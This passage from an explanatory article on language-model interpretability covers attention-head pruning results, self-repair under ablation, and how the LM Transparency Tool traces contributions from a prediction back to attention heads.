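
| Model | Pruning ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.5% | 64.8% | 64.1% |
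| Qwen3 4B | 12.5% | 64.9% | 64.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 71.6% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 67.3% | 63.1% |

This preserved accuracy better than ranking heads by the size of their weights or activations. It supports the view that many of these heads do little. They are not all idle, though, since perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 7.7 to 20.6, a much larger change than the accuracy figures indicate.

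Ablation can also underestimate a head's importance. When researchers remove a component, others often seem to compensate, an effect called self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensating components were already opposing the removed one. Suppose a head adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a later component responds by subtracting 2. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 3.

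To test this, Ahmad and colleagues weakened a signal gradually instead of deleting it. If other components switched on only when the signal was lost, their response should change suddenly. For 68 of the 81 neurons and other directions they examined in four language models, the response followed a straight line. The same was true of seven of the ten heads they could test in a well-known GPT-2 circuit, and all seven opposed the signal.

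### Starting from a prediction

Attention patterns are an unreliable way to find the heads that matter for a task. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) describes two heads in the first layer of a tabular-data model. Their attention was about equally concentrated, but only one had a large effect when ablated. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) compares heads in a vision-language model with a published ranking based on where heads attend while the model describes comic strips. The ranking's top 100 included 11 of the 16 heads found at the point where the model reads the next panel, but none of the 16 that determine the answer's language.

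Another approach is to start from a prediction and work backwards. The *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) does this for a sentence the user supplies. It begins with the final vector at the chosen position and estimates how much each attention connection and feed-forward block contributed to it. It keeps those whose contribution exceeds a threshold and repeats the process for the vectors they came from, layer by layer. This produces a graph of the main routes from the input to the prediction, and the user can adjust the threshold to show more or fewer of them.

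When a user clicks on a connection, the tool ranks the heads that contribute to it by importance. For each head, it shows the attention weights alongside a map of contributions. Unlike the weights, the contributions add up to the head's overall importance at that step, so a head that attends strongly to a sink can have an almost empty contribution map. The tool also lists the words that the head's output makes more or less likely.

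Most heads are inactive on any given text, which is a problem when browsing them one by one. The graph avoids this because an induction head, for example, appears in it only when it contributes to the prediction. HeadVis works in the opposite direction, from a head to the texts that activate it, so the two tools complement each other.

The importance scores are estimates from a single run of the model. Tufanov and colleagues say this is about 100 times faster than typical patching methods, which need a separate run for each component they replace. But the method doesn't intervene on the model, so a high score still needs confirmation by ablation or patching.

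Such a test should also check that the effect is specific to the task. Elhelo and Geva did this in Pythia 12B with the heads that MAPS had linked to capital cities. Removing those heads cut accuracy on questions about capitals from 97 percent to zero, while removing the same number of random heads left it at 95 percent. Accuracy on unrelated tasks only moved from 89 to 90 percent, so the heads seem to matter for capitals in particular.
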